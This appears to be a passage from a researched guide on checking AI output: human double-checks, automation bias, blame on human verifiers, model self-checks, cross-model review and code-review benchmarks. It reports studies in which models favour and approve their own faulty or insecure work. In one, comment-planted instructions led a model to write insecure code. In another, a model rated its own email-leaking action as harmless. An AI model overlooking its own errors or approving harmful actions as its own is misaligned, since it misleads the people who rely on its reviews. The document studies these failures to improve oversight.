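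Where the rules required it, double-checking made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. This doesn't rule out a useful benefit from primed checks, and the study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about their effect. Where double-checks were optional, nurses did them for 416 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower. The nurses may have paid more attention to checks they had asked for, or the doses they chose may have differed in other ways.

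Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. This is close to the broker's 100 hours for 1,000 letters.

Experiments have not settled the question either. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 relevant studies and rated three of them as good. In one, at a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double-check. In another, a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% of the pairs who had to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who didn't. But the two groups handled different drugs, and the numbers were too small to rule out chance. The third did not compare error rates.

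The largest trial that Koyama and colleagues describe, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards of an Australian hospital. Nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without, which at face value means that double-checking prevented less than one error per 1,000 doses. Some types of error were recorded only if someone reported them voluntarily, so the true rates were probably higher.

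Koyama and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep using independent double-checks judiciously. These positions are closer than they seem, because most of the research doesn't separate independent checks from primed ones. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they separated the two.

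According to the studies, second checks may fail because each person relies on the other or because a junior nurse doesn't correct a senior one. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the barriers to double-checking, and warns that a record of a completed check doesn't mean it was independent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with opioids, hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list.

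Even an independent second check would lose the broker money on ordinary letters. Each week, 10 wrong letters get past the first verifier. A second verifier who catches 80% of them saves 8 × €200 = €1,600. But the second verifier has to read all of the about 912 letters the first accepted, which costs about €3,650, and needless rewrites add another €450. The broker would do better to spend the time making the first check more thorough.

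Payments are different because one error could ruin the firm. The second verifier of a payment should open the contract and invoice separately, write down the payee, account and amount, and record a verdict before seeing the first verifier's. The second verifier should not report to the first. The same procedure would suit the EU's two-person check on biometric matches.

### Making the check easier to do well

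People defer to a model more when its output is harder to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The design of the verifier's screen can therefore affect how many errors they catch as well as how long the work takes.

Adding the model's explanation of its answer often doesn't help the verifier catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make verifying the output easy compared with doing the task alone. A link that opens the client's contract at the page with the deadline lets Okafor check it in seconds, whereas a paragraph on why the model chose that deadline gives Okafor more fluent text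 to believe.

Asking people to decide before they see the model's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the same summary. Okafor could read the client's email and type the amount and deadline into two boxes before the draft appears. Having Okafor draft every letter first would defeat the purpose of using a model, and typing in facts is worth doing only when a script can't look them up.

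A second randomised trial tested warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test. For each recommendation, they were shown a numerical rating and a traffic light, both based on the average judgement of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

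The gain could be small or large, and the trial can't show which of the two measures produced it. The traffic light's usefulness also depends on how well the other models recognise errors. A wrong letter with a green light may get less attention than one with no light. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that in ID checking, automated advice helped people detect rare mismatches but could also bias them.

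The order in which a verifier sees things can also affect which errors they find, and changing it takes very little effort. For *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a code change that contained two defects in different files. Thirty-four of 56 reviewers found one defect, a mishandled boundary case, when its file came first, compared with 18 of 50 when the file came last. The difference for the other defect was not statistically significant. Okafor's screen should begin with whatever would do the most harm if it were wrong, such as the deadline, and reviews of long documents should not always start at page one.

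### Taking the blame for a system one cannot control

Naming a verifier also identifies someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the way the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Much of the public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how the automated cockpit had shaped them.

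Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, takes the objection further. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe and shift responsibility from the agencies and suppliers that chose the algorithms to the staff who operate them. Green wants agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

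Okafor could easily end up in this position if the broker assigns Okafor all 1,000 letters and one goes out with a wrong deadline. The log would show Okafor's name beside "accepted", but not that Okafor had two minutes to read the letter.

The usual reply is that a named verifier must also have authority, time and evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises organisations to assign responsibility only where there is control. It distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which the system can proceed even after a reviewer records a rejection. A manager can test the arrangement by asking what would happen if Okafor rejected every letter on Monday. If the letters would still go out, Okafor would be blamed for decisions that Okafor cannot control, and the register should not list Okafor as the verifier.

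This meets Elish's objection better than Green's. Okafor will still miss some errors, as the radiologists did, even with six minutes a letter, the client file and full power to refuse. The written assignment can allow for this by making Okafor responsible for carrying out the listed comparisons and recording the results honestly, and the head of claims responsible for the number of letters, the staffing and the decision to use a model. If Okafor followed the procedure and an error still got through, the broker should treat it as a fault in the procedure. This agreement applies only inside the firm and does not bind a court.

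To meet Green's demand for evidence, the broker still needs to know what share of wrong letters its verifiers accept under normal conditions. If that share is too high given the harm a wrong letter can do, and better tools and more time don't bring it down, the broker should stop using the model for those letters.

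## What goes wrong when a model checks its own work

Checking 1,000 letters a week takes the broker's staff 100 hours. The model that drafted the letters could check them far faster and at very little cost, and some coding agents already review their own changes. But a model that misread the client file while drafting a letter may well misread it the same way while checking. In experiments, models have also rated the same work more highly when it appeared to be their own.

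### Three ways to ask for a self-check

The broker can ask the model to write a letter and rate it in the same reply, or to write the letter first and check it later in the same conversation. It can also open a new conversation, paste in the letter and the client file, and ask whether the letter is correct. A follow-up question is the easiest to set up, and it can be cheaper because the computer reuses its earlier processing of the text. In a new conversation, the model has no record of writing the letter.

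By 2024 Jie Huang and colleagues had found that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Researchers had been more optimistic about self-checks in 2023, when several groups published methods in which a model criticises and then revises its own answer. By 2024 others had also documented *self-preference*, models' tendency to favour their own text over the alternatives. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes two explanations from that period. One team linked the preference to GPT-4's ability to recognise its own writing. Another traced it to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, as their own text usually is.

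Self-preference is hard to interpret, since a strong model may favour its own answer because that answer is better. Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the work the same and changing only where it appeared in the conversation.

### Identical work, different ratings

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them released in 2025. In one coding test, models wrote repairs for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, and rated how likely each repair was to be correct. The researchers then ran the projects' own tests to see which repairs worked.

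They measured the ratings with *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen working repair is rated higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ratings have an AUROC of 1, and ratings given by tossing a coin have 0.5.

The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the repair in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so later in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. Leaving ties aside, this means a faulty repair outscored a working one in about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in 100, respectively. The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures are for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

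The ratings of faulty repairs rose more than those of working ones. If all ratings had risen equally, the broker could compensate by raising the pass mark. Because the faulty ones rose more, raising the pass mark would also reject more of the working repairs.

The effect could be much larger in security tests. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to write insecure code in the comments of program files, and kept the cases where the model complied. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a change when it was presented as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of an email that leaked confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the email appeared as its own action. The opposite shift also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

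Telling a model who had written the code made little difference to its ratings. In new conversations, the researchers told each model that it had written an insecure change itself, told it that another model had, or didn't mention authorship. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating insecure code had no consistent effect either.

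When the models rated repairs that another model had written, the AUROC was 0.99 even if the repair appeared as their own earlier message. A broker that tests its self-check on old letters written by staff could therefore get a very good result that doesn't hold for letters the model writes. The broker should test the check on the model's own new letters, in the arrangement it plans to use.

The study used short tasks, and nobody knows how the effect changes over a conversation with hundreds of steps. The 0.99 is also far better than the results of new-conversation checks in the studies below, so the drop from 0.99 is more informative than the 0.99 itself. Even so, if the broker uses a self-check at all, it should run the check in a new conversation, because doing so takes almost no extra effort.

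### How much a check improves what gets released

A new conversation removes the model's record of writing the letter, but not whatever caused the mistake. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, examined how much this matters. They gave 37 open models, none larger than 72 billion parameters, nine sets of problems, including logic puzzles, school mathematics and factual questions. Models then judged the answers in a separate prompt that presented each answer as a student's work.

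The researchers measured the benefit of a check by its *verifier gain*: the accuracy of the accepted outputs minus the producer's accuracy before checking. With an error rate *p*, a false acceptance rate *a* and a false rejection rate *r*, the gain is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) + *pa*] − (1 − *p*)

The fraction is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers. The gain then depends on how many of the 300 wrong answers it accepts:

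| Wrong answers accepted (*a*) | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Accuracy of released answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 60 | 91.3% | 21.3 points |
| 71% | 630 | 213 | 74.7% | 4.7 points |
| 90% | 630 | 270 | 70.0% | 0 |

In the last row, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, which is no better than discarding a tenth of them at random. A verifier that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones raises the share of wrong answers in the released work.

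The gain doesn't account for the correct work that a verifier rejects. If a verifier rejected 90% of the right answers and 99% of the wrong ones, its gain would be 26 points, but it would release only 73 of the 1,000 answers. Lu and colleagues designed the measure for systems that keep generating answers until the verifier accepts one, where a false rejection only leads to another attempt. When they ran such systems with up to ten attempts per question, the gain predicted the improvement well. A broker whose staff must handle every rejected letter also needs to look at *r*.

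Self-checks produced the smallest gains. Checks by other models from the same family, such as a larger Llama model checking a smaller one, did slightly better, and checks by models from other families did best. The more alike two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

Better models did not benefit more from checking their own answers. As models became more accurate at answering questions, they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other model families. In a before-and-after comparison, training that improves step-by-step reasoning made models much better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but reduced the gain from checking their own.

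One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. These figures are only a rough measure of self-checking, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything. If a model has already corrected the errors it can find, most of the errors left for a separate self-check will be ones it can't find.

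How much checking helps also depends on the task. A completed sudoku is easy to check, even if it was hard to solve, because anyone can go through the rows, columns and boxes. Checking which year a law took effect requires the same knowledge as answering the question. Checking helped more with logic and mathematics problems than with factual questions, although the gains from self-checks were small throughout. Much of what an office worker would want to check in a letter or report is closer to the factual questions.

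### Accepting one's own errors in a new conversation

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied self-checks on questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side a lesion is on. Six open models of modest size answered questions from five collections, and each model then judged each of its answers in a new conversation with the image in view. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, the share of wrong answers accepted was larger than the share of right answers rejected.

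To test whether the models were simply lenient with everyone, the researchers had each one judge the wrong answers of all six, without revealing who had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgements. After adjusting for each model's general leniency and for how convincing its errors were, they found that all six had higher odds of accepting their own errors than those of other models, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. For a model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers, this would mean accepting between about 70% and 90% of its own.

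Self-preference explains part of this. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own answers whether those were right or wrong. But the preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2 to 12), so a general preference for their own answers can't explain the whole effect.

A simpler explanation is that the model makes the same mistake twice. If it mistakes a shadow on a scan for a fracture, it will answer "fracture" and later accept that answer as correct, even if it doesn't favour its own work. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving the models the questions they had got wrong a second time, without showing them their first answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a closely related analysis, only about 8% of the new answers were correct.

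Seeing a proposed answer can mislead a model as well. The researchers took 68 questions for which one model, Phi-4, had accepted a yes-or-no answer, and showed it the opposite answer in a new conversation. It accepted the opposite answer too for 63 of them. So hiding the answer removes one source of error, but a model that works from the same image is still likely to repeat its original mistake.

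### Whether stronger models do better

The 71% figure probably overstates the problem for a leading model checking an ordinary letter. The six models were small, and in one of the study's experiments only about 41% of their first answers were right. Medical images also seem to be unusually hard to check. Five models accepted wrong answers less often on samples of everyday images than on medical ones, by 22 to 34 percentage points.

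But greater ability does not necessarily remove the tendency. Khullar and colleagues found that much larger commercial models also rated their own work more highly, and in the study by Lu and colleagues, the stronger models accepted a larger share of their own mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a 2026 study by Li, who found that weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose remaining errors were deeper. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so fewer get through in total even if it misses a larger share.

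No published study seems to have repeated the comparison of a model's own errors with other models' errors using the leading models of late 2026. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on ten newer agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The tasks came from TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 automatically graded practical computing problems. For each attempt, the researchers found the agent's first complete solution, graded it, and looked at what the agent concluded when it checked its own work.

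The ten agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases, usually by running tests or inspecting files. They detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions, with individual agents ranging from 49% to 72%. They were right 92.7% of the time when they reported an error, but only 51.5% of the solutions in which they found no error were correct.

A pass means so little partly because most first solutions were wrong. Judging from the averages, about three in ten were right, so the self-check had a verifier gain of roughly 20 points. That gain is useful, but if an organisation had released every solution that passed, about half of them would have been wrong. The agents also repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Even so, checking and repair together raised their accuracy by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last.

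The study used AI models to classify most of the agents' behaviour, which may have introduced some errors. All ten agents worked inside the same surrounding program, and they might check less often in a different one. Measuring at the first complete solution is also a strict test, because that solution may still be a draft.

Leading models also make mistakes when they check other agents' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined errors by models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. One common error was to treat partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement. A model making this error might accept a letter that answers only the first of a client's two questions.

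### Why a second self-check may add little

Adding a second self-check helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose the broker has 50 wrong letters in a week and each check, on its own, misses 20% of them. The first check misses 10. If the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it misses 20% of those 10, and 2 wrong letters get through. But if the second check accepts 80% of what the first missed, 8 get through.

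A dependence this strong can arise easily. For example, 8 of the 50 wrong letters might be wrong because the model always misreads one clause in the broker's contracts. It never catches those 8, but it catches 40 of the other 42, so the first check misses 10 letters in total. A second check catches the 2 that were missed by accident but accepts the same 8, as would a third or a tenth. Each check on its own has a false acceptance rate of 20%, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. The broker would have to run both checks on the same wrong letters and count how many pass both.

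If each wrong letter costs €200, the dependent second check saves €400 a week, a quarter of what an independent one would save. The second check may still be worth running, since a model's check costs so little, but it doesn't justify reducing the human checks.

Jin and colleagues measured the effect of adding a second self-check on one of their question sets. The first check accepted 72.5% of the wrong answers. For each accepted answer, the same model then answered the question again without seeing its first attempt, and the researchers rejected the original answer if the two disagreed. Together, the two checks accepted 64.9% of the wrong answers, so about nine in ten of the errors that passed the first check also passed the second. The share of correct answers rejected rose from 14.8% to 18.7%.

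Taking a majority vote did not help either. On two of the question sets, the researchers asked each model for nine separate verdicts and used the majority. The majority accepted 76% of the wrong answers among the cases they could compare.

Repeated revision can reduce accuracy. In another experiment, models answered again for five rounds, each time with their own verdicts and explanations as feedback, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the question set, between 67% and 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end and rated correct by the model, while only 1.5% to 5.9% had become correct. An organisation that lets a model revise its work until the model rates it correct may get more confident explanations without getting better answers.

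### Self-checks that look for new evidence

The agents in the study by Luo and colleagues improved because they could run their work and see what happened. A crash gives the model information it didn't have when it wrote the program. Running the program is less useful if the model writes a test based on the same misunderstanding as the program, because the faulty program will then pass.

Jin and colleagues built a method called MirageCheck to get new evidence from an image that the model had already seen. It rechecks only the answers that an ordinary self-check has accepted, and uses the same model in new conversations:

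1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. It then compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question that would settle the difference between them. If one answer places a lesion on the left and the other on the right, the question might be "On which side of the image is the lesion?"
2. In a new conversation, the model gets the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It records what it sees, and nobody may change the record afterwards.
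3. In a final conversation, the model gets the record and both answers in random order, without learning which came first. It chooses the answer that the record supports. The original answer remains accepted only if the model chooses it.

The second answer is meant to identify what the model should look for, rather than to count as a vote, because a question about one detail may be easier to answer correctly than the original one.

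MirageCheck reduced the average false acceptance rate from 71% to 45% in the paper's results by model, and from 73% to 40% in its results by question set. The best of the other methods averaged 59% in both. On one question set, where the researchers also reported false rejections, the false acceptance rate fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, but the false rejection rate rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. Rejecting the same number of accepted answers at random would have lowered the false acceptance rate only to 66.3%, so the method did more than make the model stricter.

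The method needed about nine model requests per answer and still accepted at least two in five wrong answers. On the hardest question set, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than an ordinary self-check. In the five-round experiment, it prevented the decline in average accuracy, which stayed at 41.3%, but brought no real improvement.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the evidence has to bear on the exact point in doubt. The researchers asked five models whether a marked area lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Giving the models the coordinate that settled the question raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 57%. When they were given the other coordinate, which was just as accurate but irrelevant, the share was 44%.

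The broker could try something similar with deadlines. It could give the model only the client file in a new conversation, ask for the deadline, and have a script compare the answer with the date in the letter. The letter's deadline couldn't influence this second reading, as it could if the broker asked the model whether that deadline was right. However, nobody has tested MirageCheck on letters, and the model could misread an ambiguous date both times.

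*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act on a user's behalf. In one example, a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who came. The agent correctly confirms the amount of the bill and the names on the invitation, but it never looks for the message in which one guest cancelled. A check that looks only for supporting evidence can pass every item and still approve the wrong payment.

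BLACKSWAN adds a check before any action that would change something. The model first states what the action should achieve. It then lists specific ways the action could be wrong before it looks at any new information, so that it can't limit the list to worries it can easily dismiss. Finally, it investigates each possible error by reading messages, files or records. If it confirms any, it must plan a different action.

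The researchers tested BLACKSWAN on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, with the model Qwen3.5-27B. On the 417 hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 58.4% of the time without a check. With ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence in favour of an action, it succeeded 63.5% of the time in the researchers' own runs, though ACCORD's developers had reported 69.8%. With BLACKSWAN, it succeeded 84.7% of the time, and 81.5% with the model's extended reasoning switched off. Whether the check looked for evidence for or against an action therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning, although BLACKSWAN's developers ran the comparison themselves and used simulated apps.

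The method has one rule that the broker shouldn't copy for payments. If the model can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion, BLACKSWAN lets the action go ahead. The researchers reason that some suspicions, such as a possible network failure, can be settled only by trying. But if the model can't settle a suspicion that the payee's bank details are out of date, the payment is unverified and should wait for L. Moreau in treasury.

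### Using a self-check as a first pass

A self-check's rejections can be more reliable than its passes. In the study by Luo and colleagues, about 93% of the errors that agents reported were real, but only about half of their passes were correct. The broker can therefore send a letter back for redrafting when the self-check rejects it, and have Okafor check every letter that passes, as normal.

Even a weak self-check could help in this role. If it accepts 71% of the 50 wrong letters, about 36 reach Okafor instead of 50. Okafor misses 20% of wrong letters, so about 7 would go out instead of 10, provided the redrafts are correct and Okafor is as likely to miss the remaining errors as before. The benefit could easily be smaller, because the self-check might find only errors that Okafor would have caught anyway. In that case, 10 wrong letters would still go out, and the broker would only avoid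 some rework.

The model's self-check could also make Okafor miss a larger share of the remaining errors, because they will be rarer. A note saying that the letter has passed an AI check could make this worse, so the broker should not tell Okafor when a letter passes. The broker can show specific doubts, such as a deadline that the model could not find in the client file, because Okafor can look those up.

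The self-check should run for a fixed number of rounds, perhaps one or two, with a new conversation for each verdict. Its instructions should ask for specific ways the letter could be wrong and, for each one, the passage in the client file that would confirm it or rule it out. A general instruction such as "Please check this letter carefully" doesn't direct the model to anything new.

The model is still not a suitable entry in the register's verifier column. Its mistakes are too closely related to the producer's, so where the producer went wrong, the model's acceptance is weak evidence that the output is correct. In some fields a check by a model would not satisfy the rules either, as the lawyer in *Noland* discovered after running his brief through other AI tools. The register can list a self-check as an extra step in producing the letter.

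If the self-check runs a script to compare amounts with the claims database, the register should name the script as the verifier for those amounts. The mailing system should read the script's result directly instead of relying on the model's report that the amounts matched.

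## Assigning a different model as reviewer

The broker could have another developer's model check the letters. Lu and colleagues found that checks by other model families helped more than self-checks. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested small models and found that the probability a second model gave an answer was usually a better guide to whether it was wrong than the first model's own uncertainty. But a reviewing model often works from the same material as the model that wrote the output, and can make mistakes in the same places.

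### What the two models still share

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. If most web pages give an outdated time limit for insurance claims, models from two developers may both repeat it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

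A letter can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two models may make the same mistake less often in letters. Kim and colleagues' figures also predate the models of late 2026, and no published update seems to cover those models.

The two models may also work from the same instructions and the same incomplete evidence. The reviewer may misread "over 65" in the price list just as the coding model did. If a client agreed a later deadline by phone and nobody added it to the file, both models will accept the old date, even if the reviewer is more capable.

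The producer's description of its work is easier to keep from the reviewer. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, describe a faulty change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. A comment in the code and the author's summary both stated what the code was supposed to do, not what it did. Every model they tested accepted the faulty line. The broker's reviewer should therefore get the letter and the client file, but not the drafting model's explanation of how it read the file.

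### How often AI products review each other's code

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) searched public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for account names and standard phrases that identify AI coding products. Of the 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests it identified, 248,641 (8.8%) had a detected AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of these, a different product reviewed 45,269, and some had both kinds of review. GitHub's Copilot wrote and reviewed four-fifths of the same-product group.

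The practice grew from fewer than 100 such pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. It may be more common inside companies, since most pull requests at a company studied by He and colleagues had an AI review by April 2026.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only AI reviews, so people may also have reviewed some or all of these pull requests. Their method also misses AI reviews that carry no recognisable signature. Because one product can run several models and two products can run the same one, the figures don't show how often the reviewing model differed from the one that wrote the code. A buyer can face the same uncertainty, and should ask the supplier which model does the review before counting it as a second opinion.

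### How many known bugs the reviewers find

To measure how well models review code, Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench from pull requests with bugs that people had confirmed. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large code collections at one company. The reviewing agent gets the project, the change and the author's description, but nobody tells it that there is a bug. It writes a list of comments, most serious first, and three other models judge whether any comment identifies the known bug.

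Claude Opus 5 did best on the open-source tasks, finding 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

Human reviewers pointed out half of the open-source bugs before the change was merged, and people reported the other half afterwards, so Yang and colleagues give a detection rate of 50% for humans. If they had chosen 800 bugs of the first kind and 200 of the second, the human rate would have been 80%. The rate therefore doesn't measure the reviewers' skill, and Opus 5's 71.9% doesn't show that the model is better than a person.

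*CR-Bench-v2*, by Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict these results. Its best reviewers found only about a third of the known defects in 174 pull requests from Python projects. The models were older, and in the two main set-ups they couldn't use tools or run code. In one set-up the model reviewed the change once, and in the other it then criticised and revised its review. The defects also came from problems reported after merging, so this benchmark has no equivalent of the easier half of CRBugBench.

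One model, GPT-5 mini, appears in both studies:

| Reviewer | Benchmark | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs reported later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | CRBugBench | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CRBugBench | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | CRBugBench | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, revising its review | CR-Bench-v2 | None included | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2, revising its review | CR-Bench-v2 | None included | 33.0% |

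GPT-5 mini found about a third of the later-reported bugs in both. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks and set-ups differed, but it suggests that newer models and the choice of bugs explain much of the gap between the headline figures.

Neither benchmark includes changes known to be sound, so neither can measure how often a reviewer objects to good work. Both also omit bugs that nobody has found yet. A reviewer whose comments are mostly useful can still miss most defects. Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it identified only 8.1% of the known defects.

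### Why company code is harder

When Yang and colleagues ran four leading models on the company's code, detection fell by up to 25.5%. A reviewer could see the bug in the changed lines alone in 46.1% of the open-source tasks but only 22.8% of the company ones. The other tasks required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. This difference between the two sets of tasks explained about a fifth of the fall. The models may also have lacked specialist knowledge that is rarely in public training data.

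Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They were less likely to find the bug when the change was larger or mixed several kinds of file.

Organisations can act on some of this by keeping changes small and giving the reviewer their internal rules. The broker's letters probably resemble company code more than open-source code, because whether a refusal is right may depend on an exception that only the claims team knows.

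### Whether several different models help

If models from different developers missed different bugs, combining their reviews should find more. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures average its results on the two kinds of open-source bug:

| Arrangement | Bugs found in top five comments | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews by the same model, merged | 60.8% | $6.31 |
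| Reviews by three different models, merged | 59.8% | $6.24 |
| One review with a request for more complete findings | 62.7% | $1.59 |

In one experiment, three different models reviewed no better than one model run three times, and changing the instructions did at least as well for a quarter of the price. However, two of the three models came from the same developer, and the agent that merged their comments into one list could have dropped a correct comment that only one model made. The experiment is therefore more useful for deciding which reviews to buy than for judging how independent the models' mistakes are.

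The broker should try better instructions before paying for a panel of models, and retest those instructions when the model changes. The same request for more complete findings barely helped Claude Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews.

### Finding a defect and accepting it anyway

A reviewer that only lists comments leaves someone else to decide whether to release the work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models make that decision for 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the standard tests of SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Each gave a verdict at low, medium and high *effort*, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

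| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

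Haiku at low effort had the worst result, 78%. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the standard tests is wrong. At that rate, a review by Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83.3% to 91.2%, a verifier gain of about 8 percentage points.

Across all settings, the models accepted a wrong patch 290 times. The written feedback identified the defect that made the patch wrong in 111 of those reviews, and part of it in 64 more. In these cases, the model found at least part of the defect but did not rate it serious enough to reject the patch.

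Opus may sometimes have been right to accept patches counted as wrong. The instructions told reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not require what the stricter test checks. An AI model made that assessment after the main results were known. The model judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches, and Opus accepted one of these at medium or high effort. Six patches are too few to establish a rate, but the 45% figure probably overstates how often Opus accepts work that a developer would call wrong.

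An organisation can hold any output for which the reviewer names a specific, unresolved fault, even if the reviewer's verdict is "pass". It then doesn't depend on the model's judgement of how important the fault is. This rule would have stopped many of the wrong patches. It would also hold some correct ones, and Shen and colleagues did not report how often the reviews of accepted correct patches raised similar concerns.

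Their results also give an estimate of how much a second reviewer from the same family adds. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28, about half of the total. If their mistakes were unrelated, Haiku would have caught about 13 of the 26 that Opus missed, but it caught only 5. If some of the 21 patches that both accepted were in fact acceptable, the models' mistakes overlap less than these figures suggest. A model from another developer might do better than Haiku.

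### When an agent acts on the review

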